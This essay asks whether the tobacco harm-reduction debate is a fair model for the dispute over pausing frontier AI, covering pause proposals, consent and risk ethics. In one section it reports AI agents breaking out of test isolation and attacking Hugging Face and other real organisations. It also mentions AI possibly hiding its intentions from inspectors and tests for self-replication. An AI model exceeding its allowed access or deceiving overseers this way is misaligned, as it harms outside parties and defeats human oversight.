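# Does the tobacco harm-reduction dispute fit the dispute over pausing AI?

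## What are the two disputes, and how is one mapped onto the other?

Tobacco harm reduction means moving smokers to less harmful nicotine products when they cannot or will not quit nicotine. Specialists in tobacco control disagree about it, sometimes bitterly. One camp wants smokers to have these products and accurate information about them, while the other wants nicotine use to end and distrusts the companies that sell the substitutes. A newer dispute is among people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. Some want to make it safer while companies go on building it, and others want companies to stop, either for a set time or until there is good evidence that they can continue safely.

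In both disputes, people who agree about a danger disagree over whether to reduce it or to do without its source, and an industry with a great deal of money at stake takes part in the argument. If tobacco is a good model for AI, campaigners for a pause resemble campaigners who accept nothing short of quitting smoking, and they would do more good by supporting safer AI. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how closely the two disputes match.

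### Smoke, nicotine and the e-cigarette

Cigarettes deliver nicotine, the addictive drug in tobacco, by burning the leaf, and the burning causes most of the deaths from smoking. Kozlowski and Abrams (2016), in *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health*, report more than 4,000 chemicals in the smoke, over 60 of them known human carcinogens. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that cigarettes and other burned tobacco products cause the overwhelming share of American death and disease from tobacco. Nicotine keeps people smoking but causes little of this death and disease.

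A product that delivers nicotine without smoke should therefore be much less dangerous. Nicotine patches and gum are the medical versions. Snus is a moist oral tobacco from Sweden, where makers follow a voluntary standard that limits nitrosamines, a family of carcinogens. An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid containing nicotine into an aerosol that the user inhales, without burning anything. In *Nicotine's new frontier*, Gan dates the first modern device to Shenzhen some twenty years ago and writes that its inventor, Hon Lik, wanted a cleaner way to quit smoking.

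Kozlowski and Abrams argue for harm reduction largely by criticizing muddled health messages. From 1987, American packs of smokeless tobacco carried a true warning that the product was not a safe alternative to cigarettes. But when a children's version of the Surgeon General's report asked whether smokeless tobacco was safer than cigarettes, it answered "NO WAY!", which the evidence did not support. A product can be unsafe and still be safer than cigarettes, and a smoker who believes that all tobacco is equally deadly has little reason to switch. Kozlowski and Abrams still call smokeless products unsafe and want to keep young people off nicotine in every form. But they want health authorities to rank products by risk and to help people who will go on using nicotine to quit cigarettes. They cite a projection of one billion premature deaths from smoking worldwide by 2100.

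They also explain why so many of their colleagues distrust the idea. In the 1960s most American health officials believed that cigarettes with less tar would cause less lung cancer. The government began testing tar yields in 1967, and the National Cancer Institute worked with cigarette companies on a less hazardous product. By the 1980s "light" cigarettes with ventilated filters made up the large majority of sales. Smokers thought them safer, companies found ways to cheat the test, and the risk did not meaningfully fall. It took researchers decades to prove it. Kozlowski and Abrams, who favour harm reduction, call that earlier attempt a tragedy, and they see the "all or nothing" stance that followed as an understandable overreaction. (The label is theirs. People who hold the stance do not describe it that way.)

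Gan, a senior vice-president at the public-health organisation Vital Strategies, argues the critics' side. He accepts that harm reduction is a legitimate aim for adult smokers and that health guidelines list vaping among the most effective ways to quit. He objects to who else takes up the product and who profits. A pooled analysis of surveys in 68 countries found that 9.2% of 12- to 15-year-olds had vaped in the past month. In a 2024 youth survey by ASH, an anti-smoking charity, over half of the never-smokers who had tried a vape said they just wanted to try it, and one in twenty mentioned quitting cigarettes. American companies spent $859 million promoting e-cigarettes in 2021. Gan concludes that the tobacco industry has taken over the language of harm reduction to sell a recreational drug, and he wants governments to regulate nicotine devices as strictly as cigarettes. His figures are good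 evidence that young people who never smoked are vaping. But they don't show how many of those people would otherwise have smoked, which a defender of harm reduction would want to know before drawing Gan's conclusion.

In this dispute, abstinence can mean giving up cigarettes or giving up nicotine altogether. A smoker who switches completely to vaping is abstinent only in the first sense. The two camps agree that people should give up cigarettes but disagree about nicotine. Kozlowski and Abrams want to eliminate the use of burned tobacco within a lifetime, so they firmly favour abstinence from cigarettes. Gan speaks of "ending addiction altogether" and of services that help users quit nicotine.

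### Whether to pause AI

The AI dispute centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers fear that these companies will eventually build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A pause would halt the training of more capable models for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

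Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which every participant thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. Nora Belrose wanted development to continue because she expected a pause to push work into illegal laboratories and into countries that care less about safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a more sceptical version of that position. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and that governments should work on resilience instead. Others want a conditional pause, in which development stops when a model crosses a stated danger threshold and resumes only on evidence of safety. Still others want a stop, which Rob Bensinger defended in the 2023 debate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*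 (2025) proposes building the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development once governments have the will to do so.

David Manheim, who took part in the debate and favoured regulation, concluded that most of the disagreement was over predictions and very little over values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. In the tobacco dispute, by contrast, Gan and his opponents want different things for the adult who vapes contentedly for forty years.

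The positions have also shifted since 2023. Frontier developers now talk about "pacing", by which they mean deliberately slowing progress at the frontier so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes frontier models, is now among those asking for less haste. In September 2026 he said that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

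### Who stands for whom

A lesson from the tobacco dispute applies to AI only if every role in the tobacco dispute has a counterpart in the AI dispute. The table lists the most natural candidate for each role and the problem with it.

| In the tobacco dispute | Proposed AI counterpart | Rival candidate, or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Frontier developer, which would have to do the abstaining | Person or business that uses AI products |
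| Cigarette | Training of ever more capable models with weak safeguards | Today's chatbot, as a consumer product |
| E-cigarette | Training of capable models with strong safeguards | A better-behaved chatbot; for superintelligence, nothing that anyone can yet test |
| Tobacco company | Frontier developer, which sells the product | No separate seller, if the developer is already the smoker |
| Health advocate | Safety researcher, regulator or campaigner | Frontier developer again, through its own safety teams |

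The developer appears in three of the five rows. If a pause is the counterpart of quitting, the developer is the smoker, because it is the one that has to stop training models. It is also a seller. When CBS News interviewed Amodei in November 2025 for *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic was worth $183 billion, and around 300,000 businesses used its model, Claude. Amodei prefers the health worker's role. In the interview, he called AI an experiment and described Anthropic as trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it. About 60 research teams there look for threats and build safeguards. Other companies have combined these roles too. In an older essay comparing AI companies with fossil-fuel companies, Alexander pointed out that two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which were then the two biggest builders.

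How a reader takes an AI developer's promises depends largely on whether the developer is compared to a smoker or a cigarette company. People sympathize with a smoker who asks for help cutting down, but they are suspicious of a cigarette company that offers a safer cigarette because of the industry's history with light cigarettes. Gan is just as suspicious of Philip Morris International, which drew 42% of its revenue from smoke-free products in early 2025.

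Some commentators do treat AI companies this way and see their warnings as a marketing trick or a bid to have rivals regulated out of business. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies are equally worried. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. This is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, but not that the safeguards work. Light cigarettes did harm because they were not safer, even though many health officials sincerely believed they were.

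Tobacco may offer no good counterpart to an employee who joins a frontier AI developer to make its models safer. An architect considering whether to design a prison comes closer, because both must decide whether to help build the thing in dispute, whereas a health worker can recommend a vape without ever having made a cigarette. Prospect magazine describes a campaign that Raphael Sperry began in 2003, whose members argued that the quality of a prison's design is secondary when the people inside should not be there. The opposing harm-reduction argument is that if the country is going to build prisons anyway, somebody should make them less cruel.

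The e-cigarette row has a different weakness. Researchers can compare vapes with cigarettes because people already use both. They can also test the safeguards on today's AI models, but they can't compare a safe superintelligence with an unsafe one because neither exists.

### Who has compared AI with tobacco

People have compared AI to tobacco in print several times, usually to make a narrower point. The best-known comparison is Amodei's. In an interview with Anderson Cooper for CBS's *60 Minutes*, which aired in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*), he said AI companies must be open about the risks of their products or they could repeat the mistakes of tobacco and opioid firms (Milmo, 2025, *AI firms must confront risks 'or repeat tobacco's mistakes'*). He was talking about concealment, and did not liken safer AI to a safer cigarette or a pause to quitting. He returned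 to the subject in September 2026, when he accused his own industry of having lied about the risks for too long and said "We need to slow down" (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, draw on an earlier part of the same history. They write that around 1965, people who wanted to protect the tobacco industry tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence, and that some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could have the same effect. They propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study the risks, and do not conclude that governments should act without evidence.

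The comparison closest to harm reduction comes from an argument about a web browser. In November 2025 Mozilla was considering AI features for Firefox, and commenters on its forum were overwhelmingly hostile. The technology writer Dash (2025) thought this was a mistake in *I know you don't want them to want AI, but…*. In a passage that Hoizey (2025) reposted under the same title, Dash says that shouting at people until they stop using ChatGPT has not worked and never will, and that only a better alternative will move them. *AI and cigarettes*, on the web-development blog Go Make Things, replies that this is like selling "healthier cigarettes" because people will smoke anyway. According to the post, smoking fell after indoor bans and advertising limits, but vapes then drew in people who would never have started. A second blogger's response, also titled *AI and cigarettes* (2025), agrees in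 part, saying that a less harmful option can wean people off a worse one but can also make a fading habit normal again.

That exchange has the right structure, with a safer substitute on one side and refusal on the other. But it concerns what consumers use, and nobody in it proposes halting model training. The reply also contains a claim that vaping might be worse for health than smoking, which conflicts with both Kozlowski and Abrams and the guidelines Gan cites. Its point about newcomers is stronger and doesn't depend on that claim.

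Some people worried about AI also make a moral version of the comparison in online discussions. One commenter argued that a job at an AI company is worse than a job at a tobacco company, since tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers feel better about themselves only because society has spent decades stigmatising tobacco. His opponent agreed that the AI job has worse expected consequences but refused to use that calculation to judge people who do not share the beliefs behind it.

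None of these people makes the full comparison, in which building AI with safeguards corresponds to using e-cigarettes and pausing corresponds to quitting smoking. This version is a constructed argument with no known author.

### When a difference damages the comparison

*Analogy bank for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses cigarettes and AI as its worked example of how to argue by analogy. Such an argument takes a conclusion that holds for a familiar case and extends it to a new case that is similar enough in the relevant ways. In the example, governments rightly regulate cigarettes and AI is relevantly like cigarettes, so governments should regulate AI. Any two things differ, so a list of differences between cigarettes and AI proves little.

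An opponent can deny that governments are right to regulate cigarettes, but more often disputes whether AI is relevantly similar. Two such objections point to real differences that don't defeat the conclusion. The first is that tobacco companies have a terrible history of lying to the public and AI companies do not. The reply is that a product dangerous enough to do more harm than good would justify regulation even without the lying. The second is that AI is much less addictive than cigarettes. The reply is that addiction matters to the case for regulation because it undermines consent, and AI development also exposes people to risks to which they cannot meaningfully consent.

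That gives a test: a difference counts against the comparison only if the inference relies on the feature that differs. A difference that passes this test and does damage is a disanalogy in the sense that matters. To apply the test, someone has to write the inference out. For tobacco harm reduction it goes roughly like this:

- Many smokers will go on using nicotine whatever health advocates demand.
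- A substitute exists, and researchers have good evidence that it is much less harmful.
- The person who switches bears most of the risk that remains, and has chosen it.
- If the substitute proves worse than expected, the harm builds up case by case, and health authorities can change course.

So advocates should back the substitute and stop insisting that people give up nicotine.

That list omits addiction, the most obvious difference between a smoker and a software company. The inference depends on smokers continuing to smoke, and addiction is why they do. If competition gave frontier developers an equally strong reason to continue, the absence of chemical dependence would not weaken the comparison. The absence of a tested substitute would weaken it greatly, because the conclusion is a recommendation to use one.

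The same gap can undermine one comparison with tobacco without affecting another. Amodei's warning depends only on a company knowing of a danger and keeping quiet about it, so it would hold even if nobody ever built a safer AI.

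## Is a pause a form of abstinence?

A pause on AI can correspond to quitting smoking only if somebody already has the equivalent of a smoking habit. Tobacco harm reduction is advice for people who smoke. *Tobacco harm reduction* (2006) argues for smokeless tobacco as a substitute and presents it as a third choice for smokers who otherwise have to "quit or die".

People who have never smoked get different advice, often from the same advocates. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, gave both pieces of advice in a newspaper article, *Chief Medical Officer for England on vaping*: "If you smoke, vaping is much safer; if you don't smoke, don't vape." The charity ASH repeats the line on a web page where it also reports that nearly 3 million British adults quit smoking with a vape in five years. The Royal College of Physicians' *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024) recommends that the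 National Health Service offer e-cigarettes to smokers in all its settings. It also recommends plain packaging, bans on shop displays and higher prices for the cheap disposable vapes that teenagers buy.

The two tobacco camps still argue about how far such measures should go, because a measure that deters teenagers from vaping may also deter smokers from switching to it. The College cites modelling in which restricting flavours keeps more people smoking than it prevents from taking up vaping. But neither camp wants people who have never smoked to start using nicotine. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) is based on the premise that harm is smallest if nobody begins and current smokers quit promptly.

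Smokers and never-smokers get different advice about vaping because they have different alternatives. Nobody yet knows what decades of vaping do to the body. A smoker can reasonably accept that uncertainty, since two in three people who continue to smoke will die of a smoking-related disease. A never-smoker would face the same uncertainty with no health benefit. The College has long preferred weighing risks to taking precautions against unknown ones, but it concedes that precaution "may prove to have merit" where non-smokers take up e-cigarettes. The market had changed by the time it said so. In *The Case in Favor of E-Cigarettes for Tobacco Harm Reduction*, Nitzkin (2014) wrote that hardly any non-smokers who experimented with e-cigarettes went on using them. Ten years later, the College estimated that between 320,000 and 840,000 never-smokers in England were vaping.

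An exception is a teenager who would otherwise have started smoking and is better off vaping. The right advice to a never-smoker therefore depends partly on what that person would do without vaping. Developers rely on the same exception when they say that somebody less careful would build superintelligence anyway.

### Existing users and never-users of AI

Whether AI already has users depends on which AI is meant. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so humanity is well past the experimental stage with current systems. Superintelligence does not exist, so humanity is a never-user of it.

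Under harm reduction, people who already use AI should then get safer versions of it, and nobody should insist that they quit. But people who have never had a superintelligence should not start. Someone who supports vapes for smokers can therefore consistently support a ban on building superintelligence. Pause campaigners resemble the "all or nothing" camp in tobacco only if they are asking existing AI users to quit, which depends on what they have proposed.

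### What each proposal would stop

In March 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable public model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause. In October 2025 it published a Statement on Superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who signed the statement, gives the full text and discusses it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that every member of the United Nations signs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, describes a treaty led by the United States and China. In the 2023 debate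 that Alexander summarised, an anonymous researcher posting as AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab argued for a conditional pause.

Two of the proposals set limits by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What it leaves alone | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Systems already on the market and most AI research | The end of the pause, after at least six months |
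| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | AI short of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| PauseAI | Training general models beyond GPT-4's level, including any that use more than 10^25 operations | Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer | A guarantee of safety, plus democratic control |
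| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Use of existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement on methods, and controls on misuse |
| The anonymous researcher's conditional pause | Further gains in capability once a model crosses a danger threshold in tests | Everything before that point | Sufficient evidence from the developer that the danger will not arise |

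The 2023 letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures but, as The Guardian (2023) reported six months later, failed to bring about a halt. Developers have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4. But critics still cite the letter as proof that people worried about AI want to switch it off, though it asked for much less. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in the market. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quotes a passage that describes the pause as "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race". The closing lines, which Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reprinted, invite humanity to enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already has, whereas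 abstinence would mean giving those systems up.

The letter's precedents also have little in common with quitting smoking. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics, none of which was a consumer product with millions of daily users.

Mowshowitz reads the 2025 statement narrowly, as saying that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence under present conditions. He says it is not a call to stop building ordinary AI. If superintelligence was years away, as the statement's loudest critics believed, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect development in the meantime. This defence works only while superintelligence is some way off, because the ban would have to cover more ordinary AI research as developers got closer to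 it.

An objection to the statement from Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, helps distinguish abstinence from approval. He said he would have kept quiet if it had called for never building superintelligence, but "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. But Ball had a point, because a vow never to do a distant thing restricts little today, whereas under a rule that requires proof, somebody must decide what counts as proof and police the work in the meantime.

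PauseAI goes further than the statement because its limit applies to models of a kind that people already use. Under its proposal, an international agency would have to approve large training runs and new deployments. PauseAI also accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it wants no one ever to train such systems. That would be abstinence, but nobody has shown scientifically that alignment is unsolvable.

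The MIRI treaty is the most restrictive of the five. Its limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of PauseAI's and less than some existing models took to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to give it on site. The treaty would also stop a good deal of research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by about a factor of three each year and would soon make it possible to train dangerous models within the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up useful AI capabilities, and they think it may have to last for decades.

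The anonymous researcher's version requires the least at the start. A developer could continue until a model did well enough on standard tests of dangerous abilities. For example, it might halt once a model could do, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The researcher preferred this to an immediate halt partly because it "doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing". It would also let alignment researchers study more capable models before the halt. Yet the same researcher thought that a complete, well-enforced ban on progress towards human-level AI might be the best outcome, and set it aside only because it did not look realistic. The Institute of Medicine similarly holds that it would be best if nobody started smoking, but that policy has to allow for people who will.

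### Approval or abstinence

Most of these proposals look more like the rules for selling a new medicine than like giving up nicotine. A drug company that must show a drug is safe before selling it is not abstaining from medicine. According to Alexander, David Manheim wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration in the 2023 debate, one that would let small models and routine uses through quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger.

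The Royal College of Physicians reports that Japan regulates e-cigarettes as medicines, Australia increasingly restricts access in the same way, and India prohibits them completely. Advocates of harm reduction object to both approaches because cigarettes stay on sale while the safer product is delayed or banned. That objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, since superintelligence would not replace a deadlier product already in use.

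A world without AI could be more dangerous than a world with it. Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thinks that without AI there is a better than even chance that within a century humanity will either have died out, most likely from engineered diseases, or be in steep decline. On those numbers, humanity is more like a smoker who needs a substitute than someone who has never smoked. These are one writer's guesses, though, and they don't rule out every pause. Alexander thinks short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds considerably.

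### Would a temporary pause ever end?

A rule that requires approval amounts to abstinence if no product can ever pass. Matthew Barnett raised this problem in the 2023 debate. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought this could happen even if campaigners wanted a short pause.

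Some of the pauses in Barnett's historical evidence were lifted, and others became lasting restrictions. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the US government lifted its 2014 halt on funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have stayed in place. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended nuclear power for three months and ended up phasing it out. Barnett also pointed to American nuclear power, where building plants was never banned but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, because regulators can keep tightening the rules.

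Barnett gave two reasons to expect AI to follow the examples that lasted. People worry that an advanced AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection, so a developer may have no way to prove that a model is safe. A long pause also becomes more frightening to end. Chips keep improving while training is paused, so developers can suddenly train much more powerful models when the pause ends. Governments that foresee this may prefer to extend the pause.

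His argument works against anyone who promises a short pause without saying how it will end. It is weaker as a forecast, because half a dozen examples can show that temporary bans sometimes last, but not how often. The two research moratoria ended once authorities had safety rules to replace them, so the length of an AI pause would depend heavily on whether anyone can write a usable test for AI, which a later section discusses. Bans also last more easily when they leave people an alternative. Governments could still test nuclear weapons underground after 1963, and most of the AI proposals would let people keep the models they have. This makes a pause easier to accept, but probably also easier to extend.

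A pause also might not last long. Training gets cheaper every year, which makes enforcement harder, and Barnett thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Alexander thinks worrying about a world dictatorship is silly, since international treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or enforce them. He expects support to collapse once the rules apply to ordinary people's laptops. Manheim did not believe that a policy would stay in place once everyone agreed it was irrelevant.

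Even the indefinite pause Barnett warns of would be abstinence only in a limited sense. Society would go without superintelligence, and perhaps without better versions of the AI it has, but it would still use AI, much as a vaper who has given up cigarettes still uses nicotine. The MIRI group has the least reason to be troubled by his warning, since it openly asks for a pause lasting decades.

### Is AI development already a habit?

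A developer might answer that humanity can't usefully be compared to someone who has never used nicotine. Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, people and businesses depend on the products, and countries are racing each other. If AI development is already as hard for its participants to quit as nicotine is for a smoker, telling them not to start is useless.

Dependence among users is the weakest part of this answer. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could keep using it during any of the five pauses, as long as PauseAI's agency approved it. They would go without the next, better model, but they wouldn't suffer withdrawal from it because they had never used it.

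Investment matters more, because much of what investors have paid for is models that developers have not yet trained. A halt would cost investors a lot of money, and they would fight it. Tobacco companies also fight rules that cost them money, but nobody calls that addiction. The word describes smokers, who often want to stop and can't. Whitty writes that most smokers want to quit and that the industry has taken away their choice by addicting them.

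Rivalry between developers comes closer to addiction. Max Tegmark, who organised the 2023 letter, told The Guardian that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from halting their work. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and calls AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. A person who keeps doing something he believes may be disastrous, because he sees no way to stop alone, resembles an addict. But a developer whose rivals all stopped would lose his main reason for hurrying, whereas a smoker would still crave cigarettes if every other smoker quit. Developers also delayed some of their own training and releases in 2026, so the compulsion is not absolute.

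A vape works as a remedy because it supplies the nicotine that the smoker craves. A safer AI model would not work the same way, because it does not satisfy the wish to stay ahead of a competitor, and it may not slow the race at all.

The idea of a habit does raise a problem for the never-user argument. A teenager knows whether he has lit a cigarette, but developers are already training ever more capable models, and nobody knows which one will turn out to be superintelligent. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, which is why they put their limit so low. Under such a low limit, developers would have to give up something they already do, which is somewhat like quitting. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, they would only have to avoid starting, but they might not learn that they had started until it was too late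 to stop.

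## Who bears the risk, and did they agree to it?

Advocates of tobacco harm reduction assume that a smoker who switches to vaping bears most of the risk that remains, and has chosen it. It is hard to say the same of people who live in a world where companies are trying to build superintelligence. Written out, the objection has five steps:

1. An adult may take risks with his own health, even unwise ones, if he understands roughly what he is doing.
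2. The risks of vaping fall mainly on the person who vapes.
3. His choice therefore counts in favour of letting him vape, even if he would be healthier without nicotine.
4. If a frontier developer lost control of a superintelligence, the harm would fall on everyone, and almost nobody outside the company chose to have it built.
5. So the developer cannot appeal to choice as the vaper can. However good its safeguards, it needs some other justification for the risk that is left.

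The idea that adults may take their own risks owes most to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Coons and Weber, in *Paternalism*, quote the passage in which he allows society to restrain a person only to prevent harm to others and adds that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". They also report a common complaint that Mill's wider philosophy cannot support such an absolute rule. The objection to AI doesn't need the absolute version, because even Mill, who would let the vaper do almost anything to himself, lets the state step in when the danger is to other people.

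### How freely do people smoke or vape?

Tobacco is a poor example of free choice, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *The Ethics of Smoking* (1989). Cigarette companies often said that smokers accept the risk. Goodin replied that accepting a risk requires understanding it, and that someone can repeat the health warning without taking in what lung cancer would do to him. Nicotine also makes the choice hard to reverse. Goodin compared choosing to become addicted with choosing to sell oneself into slavery, a choice that others have no duty to honour, however well informed it was. Since most smokers want to stop, he thought a government that makes smoking harder is often serving their own wishes.

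Later evidence on regret supports him. In *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (2017), Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues analysed a 2014 national survey of American adults and found that 71.5% of smokers regretted starting. People regret plenty of things they chose freely, so this doesn't prove that the original choice was a bad one, but these people were still smoking when they expressed regret.

Most smokers also started young. In American data from before the federal age of sale rose to 21, 88% of smokers had begun before they were 18 and almost 96% before they were 21. Vaping has the same problem, although rates vary widely. Gan reports that past-month use among 12- to 15-year-olds reaches 33% in Guam, while youth vaping in the United Kingdom has levelled off. British teenagers told researchers that they had been "handed one at a party". That isn't informed consent, which is why most countries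 that allow vapes forbid their sale to children.

People's beliefs about the product are harder to judge. In 1994 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a defence of smokers' rights that relied on the economist W. Kip Viscusi's findings that smokers know about the dangers, if anything overestimate them, and also take more risks than non-smokers in other parts of life. The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of Nayak's co-authors, spent years arguing against Viscusi. He argued that young people may well know the lifetime odds, but they expect to stop after a few years and underestimate how hard that will be. Slovic's point seems more important for consent, because a teenager who plans to smoke for two years has not agreed to the risks of smoking for forty. Some tobacco-control writers have explored a smoker's licence, under which shops could sell cigarettes only to people who had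 shown that they understood the risks.

People both underestimate and overestimate the harm of vaping. Gan complains that an official English estimate from 2015, that vaping was "95% less harmful" than smoking, led people to think it was almost harmless. Smokers who think vapes are as deadly as cigarettes may die because they don't switch.

Smoking also puts bystanders at risk. The World Health Organization attributes more than a million deaths a year to second-hand smoke. The aerosol that vapers breathe out exposes bystanders to much lower levels of toxic chemicals than smoke does, though its long-term effects are uncertain.

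All this weakens the third step, but more for some vapers than others. A fifteen-year-old who has never smoked and takes up vaping has consented to very little. A fifty-year-old smoker who switches to vaping has given more meaningful consent, even though addiction has limited his options. A cancer patient's options are limited too, but doctors still treat her consent to surgery as valid because she is choosing the less dangerous one. The teenager and the smoker each bear the main risk of their own vaping.

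Second-hand smoke is also the part of the tobacco story that most resembles AI. When researchers showed that smoke was harming bar staff and other bystanders, governments banned smoking indoors rather than asking smokers to choose a milder brand, and smokers went outside. Developers of superintelligence cannot go somewhere else to take the risks alone, and people who want to avoid those risks have nowhere to go either.

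### Outsiders who have already paid

In 2026, AI systems harmed people outside the companies that built them. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for others to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, though all of them were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

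Hugging Face had agreed to host other people's models, but neither it nor the people who keep their work on its site had agreed to be targets in a competitor's test. Anthropic had a similar failure. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, and harmful code from one model ran on 15 outside systems.

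These break-ins are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. They were offences of ordinary scale, and a company that suffers one can sue. But they happened while developers were testing models, which people on both sides of the pause debate want them to do, so even careful development can put outsiders at risk.

People who work at the companies are in a different position, since they know more and can leave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Evan Hubinger, a lead in alignment science at Anthropic, said the risk from present models is low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. An employee who believes this and stays has accepted the risk for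 himself and for his neighbours, who may not have heard of it.

Using a chatbot is little evidence that someone agrees to the company building something much more capable, though a developer might argue that people have accepted AI by freely choosing to use it. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People can consistently hold both views, just as a commuter can like his car and dislike traffic. A third of Americans in the poll thought AI's growth brought a high risk of human extinction.

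Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), whereas a vaper who is worried about vaping can at least stop.

### Why unanimous consent asks too much

A rule against exposing anyone to a risk without their consent would forbid ordinary life. Anyone who drives to work imposes a small chance of death on every pedestrian along the way without asking them. People who fly aircraft over towns, light a wood stove or go to the shops with a cough do the same. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, saw this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If harming someone violates their rights, it is unclear how large the chance of harm must be before imposing it violates them too.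 If any chance is enough, almost every action is forbidden.

AI developers are not in the wrong merely because they did not get everyone's consent. Philosophers have proposed several standards that could replace actual consent, and a developer could try to meet any of them.

One justification for exposing people to risk without their consent is a fair exchange of risks. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. He allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because pedestrians put at risk by other people's cars also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and often drive themselves. The legal scholar George Fletcher drew a similar line in *Fairness and Utility in Tort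 Theory* (1972). He thought that people who impose about equal risks on one another have no complaint, but that someone who imposes a much greater risk than he receives should pay for the damage. A pilot, for example, endangers people under the flight path who do not endanger him.

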